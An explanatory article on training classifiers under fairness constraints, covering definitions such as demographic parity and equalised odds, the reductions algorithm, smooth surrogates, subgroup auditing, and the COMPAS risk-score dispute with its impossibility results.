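# Training classifiers under fairness constraints, and how a badly chosen constraint can entrench bias

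## Fairness definitions and what it means to train under them

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that tries to keep models that sort people into classes, such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it", from treating some groups worse than others. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices all use such models. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), a model trained in the ordinary way, only for overall accuracy, tends to make more mistakes about minority groups than about the majority, and it reproduces whatever biases its training data contain. A common remedy is to train for accuracy subject to a fairness constraint, which is a condition on how the model's decisions are distributed across groups. Researchers in educational testing wrote down such conditions in the 1960s and 1970s, and machine learning researchers later rediscovered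 several of them.

### A classifier and its errors

A classifier usually works in two steps. It first uses data about a person, such as income and past payments, to compute a score meant to rise with the chance of some outcome, such as repaying a loan. It then selects everyone whose score is above a threshold. A lender that raises its threshold turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more people who would have repaid.

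A confusion matrix counts the four possible combinations of decision and true outcome. In an invented example, a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The base rates (the share of each group with the outcome, here repayment) are therefore 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, selected (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
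| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, selected (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Share of the selected who default | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |

The rates cover different people. The true positive rate covers only people who would repay, and the false positive rate only people who would default. The last row covers the people who got a loan, and it differs between the groups. The classifier wrongly selects one in five defaulters in both groups, but group B has more defaulters, so half of its loans go bad.

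In lending, a false positive benefits the applicant, at least at first, and costs the bank money. When a classifier selects people for a burden, such as detention or a fraud inquiry, a false positive harms the person who is wrongly selected.

### Four definitions, and one classifier that passes two of them

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The lender's classifier fails it, at 50% against 32%.

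Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both as alternatives to demographic parity. The lender's classifier satisfies both definitions.

Calibration requires that the same score correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. The classifier in the table can be treated as a score with two values, high and low. Among people with a high score, 80% of group A and 50% of group B repay. Among those with a low score, 20% of group A (10 of 50) and about 6% of group B (4 of 68) repay. Calibration therefore fails, and a loan officer would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the applicant's group.

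Suppose the lender now lowers group B's threshold until 50 people pass, and 2 of the 18 newcomers would repay. Demographic parity holds, but group B's true positive rate is now 90% and its false positive rate 40%, so equal opportunity and equalised odds both fail, and 64% of its loans are not repaid. The lender could also have reached parity by raising group A's threshold until only 32 people passed. This is called levelling down, because the gap closes when the better-off group loses loans, and no one in group B gains one. The two policies score the same on demographic parity. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general satisfy both equalised odds and calibration.

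A classifier that made no mistakes would select 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, satisfying equalised odds but violating demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. They add that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, which may happen without malice when training data on a group are scarce.

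In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn that a "perfect" classifier is one that agrees with the recorded outcomes, however those records came about. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if not. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, they class 13 as bias preserving, including equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration. Demographic parity is bias transforming, and they grant that such measures can go wrong too, since someone has to decide which disparities ought to remain. How much weight either objection deserves depends on how far the records can be trusted, which varies from one use to the next.

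### Accuracy subject to a limit on the gap

Written out, training under demographic parity means solving this problem:

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y)

subject to | P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) − P(h(X) = 1 | G = B) | ≤ ε

Here h is the classifier, X the facts about a person, Y the outcome (1 for repaying), and G the protected attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups the constraint compares. The first line is the error rate. The second limits the gap in selection rates to at most ε, the tolerance. At ε = 0 the selection rates must match exactly, while at ε = 0.18 the lender's original classifier already complies, so the constraint changes nothing. Equal opportunity adds the condition Y = 1 to both probabilities, so that only people who would repay count. Equalised odds also requires a second inequality with Y = 0.

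*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) expresses all of these as linear inequalities on averages, each taken over a set of people that cannot depend on the classifier. Equal opportunity fits this form because the 50 and 20 people who would repay are the same whichever classifier the lender adopts. Calibration and equality in the table's last row do not fit, because the 50 and 32 people who get loans depend on the classifier. Other methods can handle some conditions of that kind.

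Some developers replace the limit with a penalty, minimising the error plus a weight λ times the unfairness. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart et al., 2025) points out that λ controls the gap only indirectly, because the developer has to try several values and see what gap results, whereas a constraint sets the largest permitted gap directly.

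Either way, counts of yes and no decisions jump as the model changes, which makes them hard to optimise, so most methods train on smooth substitutes. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is safe. The substitutes for error and unfairness have to suit each other, because two functions that each look reasonable can still lead to the wrong decisions when combined. A developer who has trained on a smoothed rate should measure the gap again on the actual decisions.

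### Before, during or after training

Developers can intervene at three points. The first is the data. One method that Islam and colleagues describe resamples the training examples until group and outcome are statistically independent. In the lender's data, this would mean drawing group B's repayers at 1.75 times their share of the original data and group A's at 0.7 times theirs, with matching changes for defaulters, so that both groups have a repayment rate of 35%. Any learning method can then use the data. Developers hope that a classifier trained on balanced records will make balanced decisions, but this is often not guaranteed.

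Constraining training acts directly on the classifier's decisions and can provide guarantees. It usually requires accessing and rewriting the learning procedure, although the method of Agarwal and colleagues wraps around an ordinary learner without changing it.

The third option is to leave the trained model as it is and adjust its output, as the lender did by lowering one group's threshold. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with the least loss of accuracy. For equal opportunity, a separate threshold for each group is enough. Equalised odds may also need some randomness near the threshold, because two rates have to match at once. If the developer has only yes-or-no decisions, not scores, four numbers describe every possible adjustment: the chance of a final yes for each combination of group and original decision. A small linear program can find the best four.

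Researchers disagree about which of these gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues object that adjusting a classifier after training may miss the most accurate fair classifier, and that it requires the protected attribute at every decision. Against the first point, *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites a benchmark by Cruz and Hardt in which methods applied before or during training never beat group-specific thresholds on an already excellent classifier. The two claims are compatible, because adjustment is optimal when the underlying score is as good as the data allow and falls further short of optimal as the score gets worse. Islam and colleagues, who compared 13 approaches, also found that methods applied before or during training often missed their fairness target when the training data contained errors, while adjustment afterwards held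 up better. The choice often depends on whether the user has access to the model. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor, for example, cannot retrain the model and has to adjust its decisions afterwards.

### The choices inside a constraint

Anyone who writes a fairness constraint has to decide which rate to equalise, which groups to compare, whose labels to treat as correct, how large a gap to allow, and whether the deployed model may use the protected attribute.

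Islam and colleagues catalogue 34 notions of fairness, some of which go beyond group rates by comparing individuals or tracing causes. Besides choosing a definition, the developer must say whether it applies to final decisions or to scores. Defrance and colleagues note that this matters when a human official reads the score and makes the decision.

A classifier can select people at equal rates by sex and by race but at unequal rates across combinations of the two. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups and selects 60 black men, 40 black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. Men, women, black applicants and white applicants are each selected at a rate of 50%, so the employer would satisfy separate equal-rate constraints on sex and race, even though the rate for black women is 20 points lower than for white women. Constraining every combination prevents this, but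 as attributes are added, the subgroups soon become too small to measure their rates reliably.

A classifier is trained to predict recorded labels, which are often substitutes for the outcome of interest. Wachter and colleagues give the example of using arrests as a measure of crime. Label bias occurs when the recorded labels misstate the true outcomes more for one group than for another. It is hard to detect because the true outcome is usually missing. For example, a bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Defrance and colleagues found one dataset that allows a check. It covers 856 school pupils and uses people's guesses about how each pupil would do as training labels, and the pupils' actual results for evaluation. Such datasets are rare and often small.

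The tolerance can apply to either the difference or the ratio between groups' rates. US employment guidelines use a ratio. Under their "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the lender's 32% and 50% were hiring rates, the ratio would be 0.64, which clearly fails. Selection rates of 3% and 5% also fail, with a ratio of 0.6, but they differ by only 2 points and would pass a tolerance of 5 points.

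A fairness constraint has to allow some disparity because, as Song and colleagues note, no one can guarantee exact parity from a finite sample. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) allows a separate tolerance for each fairness condition, since meeting several exactly may be impossible. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a tolerance fixed in advance to separate acceptable disparities from violations. Without one, an auditor with enough data could report almost any gap as statistically significant, however trivial.

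The protected attribute is normally present in training, since the developer needs it to compute the gap. An attribute-aware classifier may also use it when deciding about a new person, while an attribute-blind classifier may not. Blindness alone does not produce equal rates, because other facts, such as a postcode, can reveal the group. But it does change how the constraint affects decisions. Song and colleagues give the optimal rule for each setting under a penalty for violating demographic parity. The attribute-aware rule shifts the threshold by a fixed amount for each group, while the attribute-blind rule shifts it for each person according to how likely they are to belong to each group, given the other facts.

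### What it means to entrench bias

A constraint entrenches bias when it preserves, hides or adds to a group's disadvantage while the classifier meets the chosen fairness measure. This can happen without anyone intending it. In the example of the employer with four subgroups, the choice of groups hid a disadvantage. Label bias can also preserve a disadvantage, even when the fairness measure looks strict.

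Suppose the files behind the original table are wrong about 20 people in group B, who would repay but are recorded as defaulters. Group B then has 40 repayers, not 20. Suppose also that the classifier selects 4 of these 20 people, the same one in five as for the other recorded defaulters. According to the files, equalised odds still holds, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. But the classifier selects only 20 of group B's 40 actual repayers, so the real rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B. An auditor working from the same files would not detect this gap. Wachter and colleagues have this sort of result in mind when they write that blind use of equalised odds "locks in" historical biases. They concede that their objection assumes at least some existing inequality is wrong, and that a reader who rejects this assumption has no reason to object to a classifier that preserves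 the inequality.

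## How training under a fairness constraint works: the reductions algorithm

Ordinary learning software minimises error and has no setting for a limit on the gap between groups. Agarwal and colleagues therefore turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. In each, the software trains on the same people but with slightly different penalties for selecting them, until the resulting classifiers together meet the limit. Computer scientists call translating one problem into another a reduction, which gives the method its name. The team released the code in the Fairlearn library. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) still uses the method as a baseline.

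### The constraint as a list of inequalities

The method compares each group with the whole population, not with the other group. The lender of the previous section selects 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, so its overall selection rate is 41%. Demographic parity with tolerance c becomes four inequalities:

rate(A) − rate(all) ≤ c

rate(all) − rate(A) ≤ c

rate(B) − rate(all) ≤ c

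rate(all) − rate(B) ≤ c

The lender's classifier violates the first and last inequalities whenever c is below 9 points. Two groups that are each within c of the average can be up to 2c apart, so a developer who wants a gap of at most 4 points should set c to 2 points. Equalised odds needs eight inequalities, four for people who would repay and four for people who would default.

These inequalities are linear, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of averages with a fixed number. This matters because the method produces several classifiers and chooses among them at random. If a coin toss decides between a classifier that selects 10 of a group's 100 members and one that selects 90, the expected selection rate is 50%, halfway between the two classifiers' rates.

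Calibration does not average in this way. Suppose that 5 of the first classifier's 10 borrowers default, and 9 of the second's 90. The default rates are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. But the coin toss produces 50 loans and 7 defaults on average, a rate of 14%, because the second classifier makes more loans and so counts for more. An algorithm that relies on the effects of different classifiers adding up cannot handle a condition like this.

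A developer can impose several linear fairness definitions at once, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that the algorithm's guarantees become meaningless if the definitions contradict each other.

### A price on each violation

A standard tool of constrained optimisation, the Lagrangian, merges the error and the constraints into one number:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ (gapₖ(Q) − cₖ)

Here Q is the probability distribution over classifiers, gapₖ is the left side of the k-th inequality, cₖ is its tolerance, and λₖ is the nonnegative penalty for each unit of violation.

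The algorithm treats this as a game between two parts of the program. The learner chooses a randomized classifier to make L small, and an opponent chooses multipliers to make L large. If the classifier breaks a constraint, the opponent can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. If the classifier meets the constraint with room to spare, any positive multiplier would lower L, so the opponent's best choice is zero. The learner therefore does best by making as few errors as it can while meeting the constraints. At equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its choice, the learner's randomized classifier solves the original problem.

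In practice the algorithm caps the sum of the penalty weights at a number B. With this cap, the learner may still accept a small violation if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, but the excess is at most about 1/B, or 2 percentage points if B is 50. The algorithm searches for the right weights, so the developer does not have to guess them, as they would with a fixed penalty.

### One round of the game

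Each round has five steps:

1. The algorithm sets the prices. It keeps a running tally for each constraint and gives a larger share of B to constraints with higher tallies.
2. It converts the prices into a cost for selecting each person in the training data. An ordinary learning program then returns the best classifier for those costs.
3. It adds this classifier to its collection. The current answer is a lottery that draws each classifier collected so far with equal chance.
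4. It calculates how much either side could still gain by changing its choice. If both gains are below a preset level ν, it stops and returns the lottery.
5. Otherwise it adds η(gapₖ − cₖ) to each tally, where η is a step size and the gap comes from the newest classifier's actual decisions.

All tallies start at zero, so in the first round the penalty weights for "rate too high" and "rate too low" are equal and cancel out, and the first classifier is the unconstrained one. If this is the lender's original classifier and c is 2 points, the tallies for "group A too high" and "group B too low" each rise by 0.07η, and the other two fall by 0.11η. In the second round, the learner is therefore penalized for selecting people from group A and rewarded for selecting people from group B.

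For demographic parity, the algorithm needs at most 16B² log(2m + 1)/ν² rounds, where m is the number of groups. Halving ν can quadruple the number of rounds, while adding groups makes little difference.

The algorithm returns a random mix of classifiers because a small change in the penalty for violating the constraint can abruptly change which classifier is best. Just below some penalty, the best classifier might favour group A by 6 points with an error of 10%. Just above it, the best classifier might favour group B by 3 points with an error of 13%. Using the first for a randomly chosen third of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero and an average error of 12%, which perhaps no single classifier of that type can achieve. The drawback is that two applicants with identical files can get different decisions.

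For developers who cannot accept this, Agarwal and colleagues offer a second version that trains one classifier for each point on a grid of penalty weights. The developer then picks the single best classifier, which may have somewhat more error or violate the constraint slightly. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider too many to search.

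### How a price moves the thresholds

Suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants. The opponent has set a penalty weight of 0.05 on the constraint that group B's selection rate must not fall below the overall rate, and all other penalty weights are zero.

Selecting one more person from group B raises that group's rate five times as much as it raises the overall rate. The learner gets a reward of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 for the first effect and a penalty of 0.05 for the second, which leaves a net reward of 0.20. Selecting anyone else raises only the overall rate, so the learner gets a penalty of 0.05. Among 1,000 applicants, the possible rewards and penalties balance, since 200 rewards of 0.20 for group B and 800 penalties of 0.05 for everyone else both total 40.

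A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. If an applicant has probability p of repaying, refusing the loan has an expected penalty of p, because refusal is a mistake if the applicant would have repaid. Granting it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, plus the adjustment δ. Granting has the lower total when p is above (1 + δ)/2.

| | Group B (20% of applicants) | Group A (80% of applicants) |
|---|---|---|
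| Adjustment δ for each selection | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Threshold, previously 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| Training weight of a repayer | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Training weight of a defaulter | 0.80 | 1.05 |

An applicant from group B with a 45% chance of repaying now gets a loan, while one from group A with a 51% chance does not. Group A's threshold moves only a quarter as far as group B's because the penalty is spread over four times as many people. The two thresholds apply only when the model takes the protected attribute as an input.

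The learning program receives the weights in the last two rows, not the thresholds. These weights make mistakes about group B's repayers count more and mistakes about its defaulters count less. The method works with any program that accepts weighted examples, whether that program fits a simple formula or a large set of decision trees.

### The guarantee and its weak point

Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the lottery is applied to new people from the same population, its excess error over the best fair lottery shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for most types of classifier, where n is the number of training examples. They also prove that any violation of a constraint beyond the tolerance shrinks as the group concerned gets larger. Group size is the number of group members in the data for demographic parity, and the number of members with the outcome in question for equalised odds.

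Small groups therefore get the weakest protection. With 10,000 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, the allowance for sampling error is ten times as large for group B. It is larger still under equal opportunity, which considers only applicants who would repay. If 20 of the 100 would repay and the true positive rate is 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 9 percentage points. A classifier can have almost equal rates across groups in training but very different rates in use. Minority groups are the most likely to be affected, even though developers often add the constraint to protect them.

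Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, had this problem with a different training method. In their income data, the race category "Other" included about 360 of the 45,222 people, or 0.8%. The constraint made selection rates nearly equal across racial groups except for "Other", and they attribute this exception to how few people in the data belonged to that category.

The proof also assumes that the learning program always finds the best classifier for the costs it receives, but real programs often find only a good one. The guarantee applies to recorded outcomes, so it doesn't protect against label bias.

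### The experiments of 2018

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets. The tasks were to predict income above $50,000 (48,842 people), reoffending (7,918 defendants), passing the bar exam (20,649 law students) and holding a prestigious occupation (60,420 people in a Dutch census). They compared groups by sex in the income and Dutch data and by race in the other two. In one more test, they split the income data by both sex and race. They trained on three quarters of each data set and measured error and disparity on the rest.

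"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compares the method with an unconstrained classifier and three other techniques. One, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the classifier after training. The other two change the training data beforehand, one by reweighting examples and the other by relabelling people close to the decision boundary.

Nearly all the techniques greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch data. The reductions method generally matched or beat the others. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Another technique often beat relabelling on both error and disparity. Adjustment after training reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more error than the reductions method had at the same disparity.

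Every classifier in the experiments could use the protected attribute, so that the comparison would be fair. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the method performs without the attribute, even though one of its advantages is that it can work without it at decision time.

### Smooth stand-ins for the real rates

The reductions method leaves the fitting to an existing program. Methods that build the constraint directly into the fitting have to deal with selection rates that jump as the model changes. Training usually changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective. Most small steps move no one across the threshold, so the selection rate stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Zafar and colleagues add that a rule about the ratio of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, is non-convex, so a search can stop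 at a solution that is best only among nearby solutions.

They replaced the rule with a limit on a covariance:

| (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the protected group and 0 if not, z̄ is the average of these values, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive for people the classifier selects. Every small change to the model changes these distances, and for common linear models the condition is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. On the income data and on a bank's marketing data, tightening c brought the selection rates closer together. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this link but did not derive it.

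The constrained classifiers closed the gap differently on the two data sets. On the income data, they selected more women and fewer men. On the bank data, the task was to predict which clients would take out a savings product, and the groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. There the classifiers closed the gap only by dropping people from the second group, because this reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues also built a version that keeps everyone the original classifier selected from the group with the higher selection rate. It closed the gap by selecting more people from both groups, but was less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

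A classifier can meet the covariance limit while its real selection rates differ widely. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, give an example in which a stand-in based on average distances is zero and the real gap is 25 points. Four invented applicants in each group are enough to produce the same figures. Their distances from the boundary are:

| Group | Distances | Average distance | Selection rate |
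|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, −3 | 0 | 75% |
| B | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 50% |

One applicant far below the boundary cancels out three who are just above it. A strict limit on the stand-in can also cause the opposite error, ruling out a classifier that satisfies demographic parity. If group A's distances were +3, +1, −1 and −1, the classifier would select half of each group, but the groups' average distances would differ by 0.5.

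Zhang and colleagues derive bounds that turn a limit on the stand-in into a limit on the real gap. They also show how to compute the largest gap any classifier could produce from given data. If 51% of male and 48% of female applicants have high grades, a classifier that sees only whether grades are high or low cannot produce a gap of more than 3 points, so it needs no constraint if the tolerance is 5 points.

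Another common stand-in replaces each yes-or-no decision with a probability, so an applicant with a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a selection. Yaghini and colleagues use these "soft" rates. They build on work by Goh, Cotter and colleagues, who expressed many different requirements as limits on weighted sums of prediction rates over chosen parts of the data. The same method can therefore enforce a minimum true positive rate as well as a limit on the gap between groups.

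Soft rates can also be misleading. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.51, while half of another group scores 0.90 and the other half scores 0.12. Both groups have a soft rate of 51%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects all of the first group and half of the second.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, address this with a steep curve from 0 to 1 that closely follows the real step from refusal to selection. If everyone's value on the curve is within 0.03 of 0 or 1, and the smoothed gap is at most 2 points, the real gap on the training data is at most about 5 points. Limiting the covariance gives no such guarantee, because distances have no upper limit and one extreme case can offset many ordinary ones. The steeper curve makes the problem nonconvex, but Khatti and colleagues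 report that this did not make training harder with their algorithm, and that steeper curves gave better results.

A fairness constraint can also apply to a stand-in that is further removed from the classifier's decisions. Asiaee and Aryan, whose method combines many simple classifiers, constrain only the weights on the training examples, and they state that fair weights do not guarantee fair predictions. In their tests, the Fairlearn version of the reductions method could reach smaller gaps in selection rates, but it lost more accuracy. The reductions method bases its penalties on actual decisions, so a violation that a smooth measure would miss still raises the penalty.

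### Neural networks, private data and several classes

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) puts the constraint inside a neural network. A final layer replaces the network's outputs for a batch of people with the closest set of outputs that meets the constraint. The network trains with this layer in place, so it learns to make predictions that need little correction.

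The layer's guarantee covers average outputs. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a salary, this may be what the developer wants. For yes-or-no decisions, the average is a soft rate, meaning the average score rather than the share of yes decisions, so the two groups with equal averages of 0.51 would pass. The output for one person also depends on who else is in the batch. Very small batches make the constraint too restrictive, so Troxell and colleagues add a running penalty that rises after violations. Individual batches may then exceed the tolerance, but over time the average violation, weighted by batch size, approaches the tolerance or a lower value.

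Fairness constraints can also be difficult to combine with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each person's influence on every training step and then adding random noise. But a group's selection rate depends on all its members at once, so the constraint can't be split into separate contributions from each person.

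Yaghini and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that, at each step, adds up the soft predictions for each group and class, adds noise to the totals, and uses the noisy totals to update both the model and the penalty weights on the constraints. One person's record can change the totals by at most 1, so modest noise is enough to hide that record. They used the algorithm to train a neural network on images and to handle 18 subgroup constraints at once on employment data. However, the noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts the rates of small groups most, and those rates already have larger sampling error.

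The original reductions method handles only two classes. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend it to several, for cases where no class is clearly favourable. Their version of demographic parity requires that, for each class, all groups have the same chance of being assigned to it, which adds a set of inequalities per class. The extended method can also impose several fairness definitions at once. They compared it with six other methods on ten data sets, seven of them with more than two classes, and report fairness improvements of up to 92%.

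### Subgroups that no one listed

All these methods enforce the constraint only for the groups the developer names. The employer in the previous section met equal-rate constraints on sex and race while selecting fewer black women than white women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, a classifier that selects every black man, every white woman and no one else. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it can also happen with false positive rates.

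Treating every combination of attributes as its own group soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and attributes such as age or income can define unlimited subgroups. A constraint also cannot cover every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it got wrong if someone groups them together afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes, such as whether a weighted sum of them exceeds a cut-off.

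They replace the opponent in the game with an auditor that searches for the worst-treated subgroup. When the aim is equal false positive rates, a round goes as follows:

1. The learner trains a classifier that balances error against the penalties for the subgroups found so far.
2. The auditor looks at the average of all classifiers to date and finds the subgroup whose false positive rate departs most from the overall rate, allowing for its size.
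3. If the departure exceeds the limit, the learner faces a penalty for that subgroup in later rounds.

The auditor's search is itself a learning problem. The auditor takes the people who do not have the outcome and tries to predict the classifier's decisions about them from protected attributes alone. If a rule based on race, sex and age predicts who gets selected better than a constant guess, that rule or its opposite picks out a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a rule is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple types of rule. In practice they use linear regression, which is fast but may miss some subgroups. An audit that finds no violation is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a violation and identifies a subgroup that is affected.

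The limit also depends on the subgroup's size. The auditor multiplies the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and lack the outcome by the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, and the product must not exceed γ. With γ = 0.005, a subgroup's rate may differ from the overall rate by 1 percentage point if its share is 50%, and by 50 points if its share is 1%. Kearns and colleagues defend some allowance of this kind because no one can measure a tiny subgroup's rate reliably. But the auditor can then overlook severe treatment of a few people, even though it looks for combinations that a list would leave out.

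They tried the method on records of 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups from 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always answering "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. The most accurate classifier had an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025, which could mean a false positive rate 10 points from the overall rate in a subgroup with a share of 25%. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error to about 21%, and the settings in between raised it less.

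This left open whether the problem arises when a developer constrains only the listed groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using the community data and records of law students, school pupils and incomes. They used Agarwal and colleagues' method to train classifiers with equal false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then ran the auditor on the results and often found substantial violations in subgroups. Training with the auditor reduced these violations, in many cases with only a mild loss of accuracy.

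The data sets were small (396 to 2,053 records), and Kearns and colleagues trained and audited on the same records. Some of the subgroup gaps may therefore reflect chance patterns that would not recur among new people. The gains from the auditor may also be smaller outside the training data, especially for small subgroups.

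## Pretrial risk scores in Broward County: which errors to equalise

The best-known dispute over which rate to equalise concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to help decide whether to release or detain people before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and race is not an input.

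In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score predicts reoffending equally well for black and white defendants. The two sides measured different things, and the same records support both measurements.

### What the records show

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the scores of 18,610 people, which its reporters obtained from the county sheriff. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. "Reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. To compare errors, the reporters treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk". They had two years of information on 7,214 people, including 3,696 black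 and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
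| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe based its reply on precision, the share of people labelled higher risk who went on to reoffend, which is similar for the two groups. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to calibration. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

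ProPublica also found a racial gap in false positive rates when it counted only scores of 8 and above as higher risk, instead of 5 and above, which some critics considered too low. The rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

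*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept some reoffenders whose scores were less than two years old, while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from about 36% to 45%. The mistake inflates the base rates and the precision but does not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

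### The identity that links the two claims

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Consider a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the classifier correctly flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR). For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so a precision of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

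FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with precision and true positive rate both at 60%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
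| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The group with the higher base rate of reoffending has more wrong flags because more of its members are flagged. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

In Broward County, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for black defendants, and 0.85 from the score's slightly higher precision for them. Base rates therefore account for much of the gap but not all.

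A developer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculates that keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to that for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it is better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ and equalise the false positive and false negative rates.

### The impossibility theorem

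Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
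- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

For scores, the balance conditions are equivalent to equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

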